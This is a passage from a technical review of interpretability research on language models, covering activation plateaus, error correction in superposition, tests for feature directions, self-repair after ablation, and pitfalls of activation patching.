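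Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but the results of their larger comparison also fit a simpler description, that the regions correspond to differences in the final token. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the pairs of passages with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, even when they had little else in common, and the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After only one layer, an activation may still mostly encode its own token.

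Stable regions are different from the linear regions of a ReLU network. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the network computes a fixed linear function plus a constant. All the activations with the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region, also called a polytope. The output can change quickly inside a linear region if the slope is steep. A stable region can contain many linear regions, provided that the slope is small in all of them. For example, take

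$$f(x) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.45) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.55).$$

This function is 0 up to 0.45, rises to 1 at 0.55 and stays there. It has three linear regions but only two stable ones, because the middle one is the boundary between the other two. Adding 100 units that switch on at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, each with an output weight of 0.0001, gives the function about a hundred linear regions in this range but changes its value by at most about 0.005.

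Qwen2 uses smooth functions instead of ReLU, so Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the last layer's MLP gates had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. Usually hundreds or thousands did, although the path seemed to cross only one boundary. An explanation listing every gate's state would therefore include many differences that hardly affect the output.

### How the layers build a plateau

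In 2025, researchers traced plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter, and the boundaries sharper, with every additional layer between the point where the researchers moved the activation and the point where they measured the effect. No single layer produced the plateaus, though early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

A simple rule illustrates how small effects can build up like this. Suppose an activation lies a fraction $x$ of the way from $A$ to $B$, and each layer replaces $x$ with $3x^2 - 2x^3$. This leaves the two ends and the midpoint in place and moves every other point between them towards the nearer end. Over three layers, 0.3 becomes 0.22, 0.12 and then 0.04, while 0.7 becomes 0.78, 0.88 and then 0.96, so two points that started 0.4 apart end up 0.92 apart.

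The researchers also froze one type of component at a time, holding its outputs at their average over the path. Freezing the attention outputs made little difference, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs were most sensitive to their inputs at the boundaries, where more of their neurons switched on or off. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, likewise conclude that MLPs mainly refine and stabilise a prediction after attention has gathered the context. However, they suppressed attention from a chosen layer onwards instead of moving activations, so their evidence about plateaus is indirect.

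*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up so far and covers Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers passed circles of activations through the layers and measured where neighbouring points moved apart or together. Real activations lay in "basins", areas where points spread apart relatively little. Over several layers, a barrier formed between two real activations, a region where points spread apart much more. Pairs of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones mostly shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

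Finlayson and colleagues could also distinguish synthetic activations from real ones by how their length changed between layers. Real activations usually got longer from one layer to the next, but many synthetic ones got shorter. At the layer that best separated the two in each model, a randomly chosen real activation grew more than a randomly chosen synthetic one at least 96% of the time. After further layers, the synthetic activations began to grow more like real ones, which suggests that the model had moved them towards more ordinary regions of activation space.

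A perturbed activation could still end up in a typical region that belongs to a different output, rather than returning to where it started. The 2025 study *Transformer Dynamics* leaves a similar question open. Researchers moved residual-stream states to distant points and saw them return towards the average path through the layers, most reliably from the middle layers. An activation that returned only to the average path would have lost whatever was specific to its input.

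### Ignoring noise or receiving a small push

Plateaus appear even when the perturbation is large relative to the activation's length. A rotation of 40 degrees moves an activation by two-thirds of its length, and the same rotation has an immediate effect on the output when it starts from a random point.

But a large random perturbation can move an activation very little along the directions that affect the output, as with the distance to a decision boundary. In 768 dimensions, a completely random rotation of 40 degrees typically changes the activation's component along any given direction by only about 2% of the activation's length. Heimersheim and Mendel matched their random directions to the spread of real activations, so the figure would differ in their experiment. Still, a network could pass this test merely by having thresholds, like feature B in the earlier three-feature example, which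 stayed off until the sideways shift reached 0.58.

The length of a perturbation is also a poor guide to its effect. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to the MLP outputs of language models and found only a weak correlation between a vector's length and the change in the loss. The effect of a perturbation could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

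A push may have little effect on a network's output because later layers leave the shift in the residual stream without using it, or because they remove it. If no later layer responded to the shift, the final activation would differ from the original by exactly that shift, and the distance between them would increase at a constant slope of 1 as the shift grows. A lower slope would mean that later layers had removed some of the shift. The freezing experiment shows that plateaus in GPT-2 Large depend on the MLPs, but not that the MLPs remove the shift. They could instead add a difference between $A$ and $B$ large enough that the original shift matters little in comparison.

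The shrinking synthetic activations are better evidence of removal, because a layer can shorten an activation only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also reports neighbouring layers that systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open-source model families. This shows that layers cancel parts of the residual stream, though not that they cancel a researcher's perturbation.

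Some theories of superposition predict that networks have to correct small errors, and plateaus fit this prediction. But a network without superposition could have plateaus too. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that their result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that no text produces.

### Activations assembled from latents

If an activation were just a collection of independent features, and autoencoder latents matched those features, a new combination of latents should behave like a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing the active latents of a real activation, typically about 21, in one of two ways. The simple mix replaced each latent with one that was active about as often, and kept the same strength. The structured mix also tried to preserve the angle between each latent's direction and that of the strongest latent.

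They then moved real activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the final activation changed fastest. In a separate test, they started from each kind of target and moved in random directions to see how strong its plateau was.

| Kind of activation | Length of move at the steepest change | Plateau around it |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.6 | Strongest |
| Reconstruction of a real activation | 20.7 | Present |
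| Structured mix of latents | 21.7 | Similar to a random point's |
| Simple mix of latents | 24.8 | Weakest |
| Random point with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 | Weaker than a real activation's |

The structured mix resembled a real activation when used as the target of a perturbation, but much less so when used as the starting point. Reconstructions did well in both tests, so the autoencoder can record enough about a real activation to preserve its plateau. The mixes must therefore fall short mainly because of which latents they combine.

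This result is evidence against treating an activation as a set of independent latents, but not against feature-level accounts that also describe how features occur together. The structured mix didn't account for which latents tend to be active together, and it didn't fully reproduce the angles between them. Some mixes may also have combined properties that never occur together in text, so training would not have encouraged stability there. An account that works on ordinary text could fail in the same way when a researcher switches on an unusual combination of latents. However, the experiment used only one layer of one small model.

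### Reconstruction errors and their baselines

Reconstructions had looked worse in an earlier test. Replacing residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. The autoencoders seemed to make errors in unusually harmful directions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the random points were too mild a comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the random errors were spread evenly over all directions. A fairer baseline is the difference between two random activations that have the same covariance as real ones. With this baseline, the gap generally narrowed and almost disappeared at layer 6, but it still varied considerably between layers.

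Moving along the difference between two unrelated activations also avoids fading out the original activation $h$. Moving from $h$ towards another activation $h'$ means adding a multiple of $h' - h$, which fades out $h$ as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim found that this fading makes a move more disruptive, so comparing such moves with reconstruction errors would be unfair.

Reconstruction errors do have structure, though. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, and often over 90% of the variation in its size. In the middle layers, the size of the rest of the error vector stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, so larger autoencoders may never eliminate it. Both parts increased the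 model's loss in proportion to their size.

Engels and colleagues say the unusual harm disappears under the better baseline, which is a stronger conclusion than the layer-by-layer results support. Even an error that is no more harmful than a typical perturbation of the same length can substantially reduce performance. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result by Gao and others in which reconstruction errors reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with 10% of the computation.

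End-to-end autoencoders are trained to preserve the network's output, so replacing activations with their reconstructions changes the output less. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the errors of such autoencoders, the predictions changed little up to a length of about 50 and then changed sharply. These autoencoders can make large errors in directions that have little effect on the output, so preserving the output doesn't show that they have described the whole activation.

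An autoencoder with a small reconstruction error may still explain behaviour poorly. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at one place in Gemma 3 1B. Autoencoders that left more of the variance unreconstructed showed almost no tendency to give larger errors in predicting whether several latents together would raise or lower a behavioural score.

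### At the edge of a plateau

A small change to an activation has little effect inside a plateau but can have a large effect near its edge. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved from one real activation to another, the steepest change usually came between 30% and 70% of the way. Most real activations could therefore be moved a fair distance toward another before the model's response changed much. But the paired activations mostly came from unrelated texts, and a prompt for which the model gives two answers similar probabilities may start much closer to an edge.

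Plateaus justify leaving out some of the detail in an activation, but they don't show that features should replace the activation. We could also explain an output by the activation's region. Finlayson and colleagues show that regions can be useful for this. They steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, adjusting each step so that the activation landed in the neighbouring basin. On text not used for tuning, 6.6% of predictions were non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed step. "The activation was in the Chinese basin" is a coarser explanation than a list of features. It would be enough for some questions about the output language, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose one Chinese word over another.

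Ordinary rewording of a question can also change a model's answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, reworded multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. Of 2,394 rewordings of questions that Qwen had answered correctly, 193 led to a wrong answer. Some large internal shifts did not change the answer, while smaller ones did.

To predict the failures, they combined three measurements: how far the correct answer's score led its closest rival's before the rewording, how much the rewording moved the activation at a late layer, and how much that shift grew over the next two layers. For Qwen, the combination ranked a harmful rewording above a harmless one about 95% of the time. They picked the layers using the same questions, so this figure may be somewhat optimistic.

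The location of the edge also depended on the rest of the prompt. A further test on Qwen used four different orders of the answer options. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. An explanation of such a failure therefore has to include how close the original prompt was to the edge, as well as the rewording.

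## Whether networks respond more to changes along feature directions

A network could have activation plateaus because it is equally insensitive to all small changes to an activation, or because it is insensitive to most changes but remains sensitive to changes along feature directions. The second pattern would be evidence that features are part of how the network works. The problem of computing with more features than neurons gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern.

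### Interference and error correction

With more features than dimensions, linear readings always suffer some interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the minimum. With $M$ features in $n$ dimensions, and every reading scaled to give 1 for its own feature, the average squared interference between two features is at least

$$\frac{M-n}{n\,(M-1)} .$$

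For the earlier three features at 120 degrees in a plane, this is 0.25, the square of their interference of −0.5. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.015. If 100 features were fully on and their interference had random signs, each reading would be off by about 0.15.

An error of that size may be harmless in a single reading, but later layers have to compute with these readings. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how they could do this. In its main task, each of many features is on or off, and the network has to compute whether both features in each pair are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The paper's solution instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and still subtracts 1 from their sum, so a neuron is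 active when at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer then determines whether features 1 and 2 are both on by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose five neurons read features 1 and 2, and one of the five also reads feature 3. If only features 1 and 2 are on, all five neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only features 1 and 3 are on, the neuron that reads all three outputs 1 and the others output 0. The average is then 0.2, although it should be 0 because feature 2 is off. Such errors stay small as long as few features are on at once, and a layer can detect far more pairs of features than it has neurons.

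The next layer then starts from 0.2 instead of 0, and over many layers the errors can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which returns the same superposed features with less interference. If every feature had its own neuron, any function that is flat near 0 and near 1 would reduce the errors. For example, the rule $3x^2 - 2x^3$ from the earlier illustration of plateaus turns 0.2 into 0.10 and 0.9 into 0.97. They prove that a layer can also correct errors when it has fewer neurons than features. With both kinds of layer, a deep network with $d$ neurons per layer can carry out logic circuits with roughly $d^{1.5}$ features per layer.

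The proof applies to very wide networks and to features that are either on or off, with few on at a time. It shows that error correction makes deep computation in superposition possible, but not that every network computing this way must have it. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also achieve unlimited depth by eliminating the error. A deep network probably needs some such mechanism, but a short computation might not.

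### Networks that learn to compute in superposition

Training doesn't always lead to computation in superposition. One toy model with 50 neurons was trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active inputs. It seemed to compute more than 50 of these functions, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced this result to a flaw in the set-up, which mixed other inputs into the target outputs (*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, 2026). Without the flaw, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the rest.

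Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got a different result by training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network can either make errors of 0.8 on half of its outputs and none on the others, or errors of 0.6 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.32 for the first option and 0.36 for the second, so training on squared error favours the first. The average fourth power is 0.20 for the first and 0.13 for the second, so training on the fourth power favours the second. Their network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The best solution they considered without superposition had about 26 times the trained network's loss.

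The trained network gave each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When the researchers moved the values from one input's neurons to the neurons of another input with a code of the same length, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. This network has only one hidden layer, so we can't infer from it whether deeper networks learn to correct errors. Language models also train on a different loss, so neither result settles whether they compute in superposition.

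### Comparing two directions with their mixture

A network that corrects small errors should respond more to a step along a feature than to a random step of the same length. A step of length 1 along a feature raises that feature's reading by 1, while a random step of length 1 barely changes any one reading. The network should therefore cancel the random step and pass on the step along the feature.

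Heimersheim and Mendel suggested in 2024 that a change along a single feature should leave the plateau sooner than one spread over several features. They had no feature directions to test, so they used the difference between two real activations, which they expected to involve a few hundred features. In GPT-2, changes along these directions left the plateau sooner than changes along random ones. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because better baselines might explain much of the gap.

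*Finding features in transformers* (2026) describes a test with contrastive directions. To compute a contrastive direction, researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other. In three language models, contrastive directions for gender, natural language and programming language changed late activations at much smaller angles than random directions did. The directions of sparse autoencoder latents mostly behaved like random ones.

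Sensitivity alone is weak evidence that a direction is a feature, though. Unless a network responds equally in all directions, some must be more sensitive than others, whether or not it has features. In the main test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared directions with mixtures of them:

1. Record the activation after an early layer, usually the second, at the last token of a five-token piece of web text. Do this for 30 texts.
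2. Choose two candidate directions, and adjust them to be perpendicular to the activation and to each other.
3. Rotate the activation towards one direction, keeping its length the same, and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved, and take the median over the 30 texts.
5. Find the smallest angle at which this median passes a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle.
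6. Repeat for the other direction and for many mixtures of the two.

The threshold for each pair of directions was half the largest response that both could reach individually. A single threshold for all pairs didn't work because, by one measure, some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others.

They then modelled the response to a change $v$ as

$$R(v) = G\Big(\sum_i s_i\, |w_i \cdot v|^p\Big),$$

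where $w_i$ is a feature direction, $s_i$ is the network's sensitivity to it, and $G$ turns the sum into a response. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions alone, and $\alpha$ that of a mixture with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. If the other features contribute very little, the model implies

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

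The exponent $p$ is the only unknown, and the researchers fitted it to the measured angles. If the two directions are equally sensitive and $p = 2$, every mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. If $p$ is higher, a mixture needs a larger angle to break it. As $p$ grows without limit, each direction gets its own threshold, and movement along one doesn't count toward the other's.

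Dividing by $\sin\alpha_1$ and $\sin\alpha_2$ removes the difference in sensitivity between the two directions. A direction can therefore have a high exponent even if the network isn't very sensitive to it.

### Why an exponent of 2 is too low

With $p = 2$, the network can't be especially sensitive to more directions than it has dimensions. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, with equal sensitivities, a change of length 1 along A gives a sum of $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$. A change of length 1 perpendicular to A gives $0 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5$. The sum is the same in every direction, so the network responds no more to a change along a feature than to any other change of the same length.

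In general, the sum for $p = 2$ is $v^\top\! A\, v$ with $A = \sum_i s_i w_i w_i^\top$. In $n$ dimensions, this matrix has $n$ perpendicular axes, and the response along them determines the response in every other direction. No direction is special if the response is the same along all the axes, and if it differs, some mixtures of the most sensitive features produce a larger response than the least sensitive features. In both cases, the response can't single out 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, though this limit doesn't apply when the exponent is above 2.

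### The measured exponents

The test in Gemma 2 9B used three kinds of candidate feature and three controls. The first kind was contrastive directions for 14 concepts (such as gender, honesty and wealth), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The researchers kept only the 318 pairs of these directions that were already nearly perpendicular. The second kind was the 33 most active sparse autoencoder latents. The third came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions that change a later layer as much as possible.

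Two of the controls were random directions and principal components (PCA), the directions in which activations vary most. The third and most demanding control was random-difference directions. The researchers built these like contrastive directions, but from unrelated prompts, so the directions share the statistics of real activations but don't represent a concept.

The last column below gives the extra distance that an even mixture has to go, which the next part explains.

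| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

The contrastive result is the most secure. It held in all six models, which came from different model families. It also held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts or the measure of the response. Across these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

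The evidence for MELBO is weaker, because its interval overlaps with those of all three controls. The method itself may also account for part of its exponent. If a search finds two separate peaks of sensitivity, the network must be less sensitive somewhere between them, which pushes the exponent above 2 whether or not the peaks are features.

The result for autoencoder latents is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that moving along these latents breaks the plateau no sooner than moving in random directions. Both results can be true because the two tests measure different things, but the error-correction hypothesis predicts that features will do well on both. The later test also used only the most active latents from one autoencoder on one model, which may not be typical.

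### The size of the effect

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation simplifies to

$$\sin\alpha_{\text{mixture}} = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}\,\sin\alpha_{\text{single}} .$$

At $p = 2.4$, an even mixture breaks the plateau about 6% farther out than a single direction does, measured by the sine of the angle. The difference is 14% at $p = 3.2$ and would be 41% with fully separate thresholds. For example, if each direction alone broke the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mixture would break it at 32 degrees when $p = 2.4$.

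Predicting the edge of the plateau from the two single-direction angles with $p = 2$ would be off by only about two degrees. The exponent is therefore better evidence that the network treats some directions as special than that we need to know those directions to predict how far an activation can move.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because a contrastive direction only approximates the feature it stands for. They checked this with a toy model from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). The model receives a long list of numbers in which two entries are 1 and the rest are 0, with noise added to all of them. It has to remove the noise using fewer neurons than there are entries. Each entry is a feature, so the true feature directions are known.

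Along the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. In one network, the plateau ended at a distance of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.7 along an even mixture of two, and 5.9 along random directions. When the researchers tilted the directions until their cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models.

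So the measured exponents are consistent with a higher true exponent, but also with a true exponent of 2.4 measured along accurate directions. The toy model may also be biased towards high exponents. Its neurons compute $\tanh^3$, which behaves like $x^3$ near zero. This shrinks small inputs much more than large ones, so a stronger response to concentrated changes is almost automatic.

The fitted exponent could also be too low because the fit assumes that the other features contribute almost nothing, since each is nearly perpendicular to the change. There may be so many of them that their small contributions add up. With 100,000 equally sensitive features in 4,096 dimensions and random overlaps, the others would together contribute about five times as much as the feature itself at $p = 2.4$. Their contribution would be about the same in every direction, which would pull the fitted exponent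 towards 2. A model with far fewer features, or with very unequal sensitivities, would have less of this problem.

### Other reasons for a high exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that training could have made networks robust by surrounding real activations with broad basins, like those that Finlayson and colleagues describe. Such basins would explain the plateaus without any correction of interference. They would not explain why moving along contrastive directions leaves the plateau sooner than moving along their mixtures, when the same isn't true of the controls.

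The other alternative they discuss might explain both. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may move perturbed activations back to it. A contrastive direction leads from one group of real activations towards another, so it may run roughly along the surface. A mixture of two such directions may point partly away from it, and would then have less effect even if neither direction was a feature. The random-difference control doesn't rule this out, because an average over unrelated pairs of activations needn't lead towards any real group. But at least some mixtures seem to produce meaningful activations. When the researchers steered Gemma towards both poverty and femininity, it continued "The other day I met someone who" with a description of a homeless woman.

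Error correction could also be more limited. The self-correcting layers that Patrawala and colleagues found act on a small subspace. Such correction could make a network less sensitive in some dimensions, but it wouldn't single out more directions than there are dimensions, so it can't easily account for an exponent above 2.

### Using the exponent to find features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions with high exponents, a method that needs no labelled prompts or autoencoder. In their preliminary experiments, the search turned up directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They now think an exponent above 2 is necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

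Vaintrob (2026) ran a related search in *In search of natural features*, with a similar outcome. For each direction, he measured how much more an MLP layer in GPT-2 small amplified changes along it when the activation was already large in that direction than when it was small. A linear layer would score zero. Autoencoder latents scored higher than ordinary activations, which is further evidence that the network responds to them differently, but some other directions scored higher still. When he started from over 100,000 different activations and repeatedly adjusted the direction to raise its score, he always ended up at one of the same four directions. They corresponded to the word "the", blank space, the continuation of a word, and abstract nouns. The exact set depended on details of the method, but four directions are far too few to explain what a language model does.

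Many different directions can also have similar, strong effects on behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) started from one MELBO direction that made a model write code and found hundreds of others, all perpendicular to one another, with much the same effect. They seem unlikely to all be separate features.

Directions that seem useful on other grounds can also fail the test. The J-lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), assigns a direction to each token. Researchers fit it by averaging how small changes to an activation affect the second-to-last layer, as *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* describes. In a follow-up on Qwen3.6-27B, Ferreira da Silva reports that contrastive directions again had exponents above 2, but that 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words showed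 no sign of being special. Because the J-lens otherwise seems to work well, he and Heimersheim became less confident in both the J-lens and their own test.

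## What removing or altering a part does and does not show

A network can be sensitive to a direction even if the direction doesn't play the role described in an explanation. To test the role, researchers alter that part of the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose the explanation is that one layer of a language model looks up the city for "The Eiffel Tower is in", and later layers copy it into the answer. Ablating that layer's output should then make "Paris" less likely. Patching in the layer's output from "The Colosseum is in" should change the answer to "Rome". Steering the model by adding a direction for Rome to the activation should also change the answer to "Rome".

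A successful test shows that a change has an effect under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests when researchers change the activations at one layer. This shows that the layer can affect refusal on those prompts. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the same mechanism to refuse, or that the change would still work against a new way of tricking the model.

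Researchers also test whole circuits by ablation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves performance on the task unchanged. The result depends on how researchers ablate, such as whether they replace the original output with zeros, an average or the output from another text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* lists six ways such experiments vary. When tested with a more precise method, two of the three published circuits it examines were much less faithful than their discoverers had reported.

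### When later layers make up for the loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer if all later layers stay as they were. Its total effect is how much the score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though we might expect it to be larger because removing a layer could also disrupt the layers after it.

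Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was removed, restoring about 70% of the score the answer had lost. This figure combines two responses. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more once an earlier one was gone, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which often lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less.

The MLPs' response to an ablation can occur without any backup mechanism. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a score, and a later MLP always subtracts 70% of whatever the layer added. The layer's direct effect is 10, but removing it lowers the score by only 3, because the MLP no longer subtracts 7. This can look as if the MLP repaired 70% of the damage, although the MLP applies the same rule before and after the removal. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

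Such cancellation also happens in ordinary runs. Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B between zero and twice its normal strength, and measured how the next layer reacted. The next layer opposed the output more as it grew stronger, almost linearly. When the output was removed completely, the next layer often supplied part of it instead, adding something in the same direction, especially early in the network.

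The amount of repair also varies widely between inputs. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average. But for the same head, later components made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject rules such as "late heads are repaired by 70%".

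Some of the repair comes from the rescaling step that the earlier formula for the residual stream left out. Before computing its scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger. If the correct token has a score of 10 and we remove a head that contributed 0.5, the score should fall to 9.5, but if the rescaling makes everything 2% larger, it falls only to 9.69. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step.

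A small effect from removing a part doesn't show that the part is unimportant. Another part may have taken over, or a later layer may already have been cancelling most of its output. One way to find out is to remove the suspected backup as well, as experimenters did in the mouse study that Hu and colleagues describe. Testing every pair quickly becomes a lot of work, because a model with 1,000 attention heads has about 500,000 pairs. McGrath and colleagues instead ablated one layer at a time and recorded how the contribution of every later layer changed, which shows where to look for a backup.

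### Patching through a dormant pathway

Self-repair can hide the importance of a part that the network uses. Patching can produce the opposite error and make a direction look important when the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, explain how this happens. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1 from run A into run B, researchers replace B's activation with

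$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v .$$

Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, but raising it to 1 would make a later layer switch to A's answer. The activation is therefore $(1, 0)$ in A and $(-1, 0)$ in B. If we patch B along the diagonal, $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, the dot products are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so we add $1.41\,v$, or $(1, 1)$, to B's activation. This gives $(0, 1)$, and the network produces A's answer.

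The patch uses a difference that otherwise has no effect on the network's output to switch on a normally dormant pathway, so the diagonal wrongly appears to be the direction that carries the information. The parasite features described earlier arise from the same geometry, but in that case the network regularly used the second coordinate.

Patching the whole activation exposes the error in this example. B's activation becomes $(1, 0)$, and the answer stays the same because the second coordinate is still 0. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, which the model has to complete with the name of the person who receives something. They searched one MLP for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching along that direction reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 47%, but patching the entire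 MLP activation increased the lead by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the lead, even after the same restriction.

The developers of the patching method disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), although Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They point out that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failed search, not a convincing illusion. Measuring the correct name's lead can exaggerate an effect. If that name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead is halved but the answer is the same. They also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, which fitted each direction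 to a single pair of facts. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", and they argue with a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units:

- the first equals $x$, but the output ignores it;
- the second is always 0, and the output counts it twice;
- the third equals $x$, and the output counts it once.

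Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output is 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units changes them to $(3, 2, 1)$ instead, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Everyone agrees that the network normally uses the third unit. But when Wu and colleagues restricted the third unit's direction to the part the output can read, the patched output was only 1.8, so the check seems to rule out the right answer.

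This result depends on leaving the restricted direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The diagonal, rescaled the same way, also gives 5, so the check rejects neither direction in this network. Wu and colleagues are still right that, in general, overlap with directions that later layers ignore doesn't prove that a patch worked through the wrong route. A better test here is to hold the second unit at 0, its value in every ordinary run. Patching the third unit then still gives 5, but patching along the diagonal gives 1.

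### States the network never reaches by itself

The diagonal patch gave the second unit a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often create unnatural activations. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. Swapping coordinates between points in a region is certain to give another point in the region only if the region is a box aligned with the axes.

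Grant and colleagues then compared altered and natural activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a version of distributed alignment search. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differ from each other. Steering can change activations much more, and some experiments multiply a latent's strength by up to 15. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering needs large multiples because the next layer cancels smaller changes. They found that this correction begins to weaken once a layer's output is more than doubled, but they didn't test the idea by steering.

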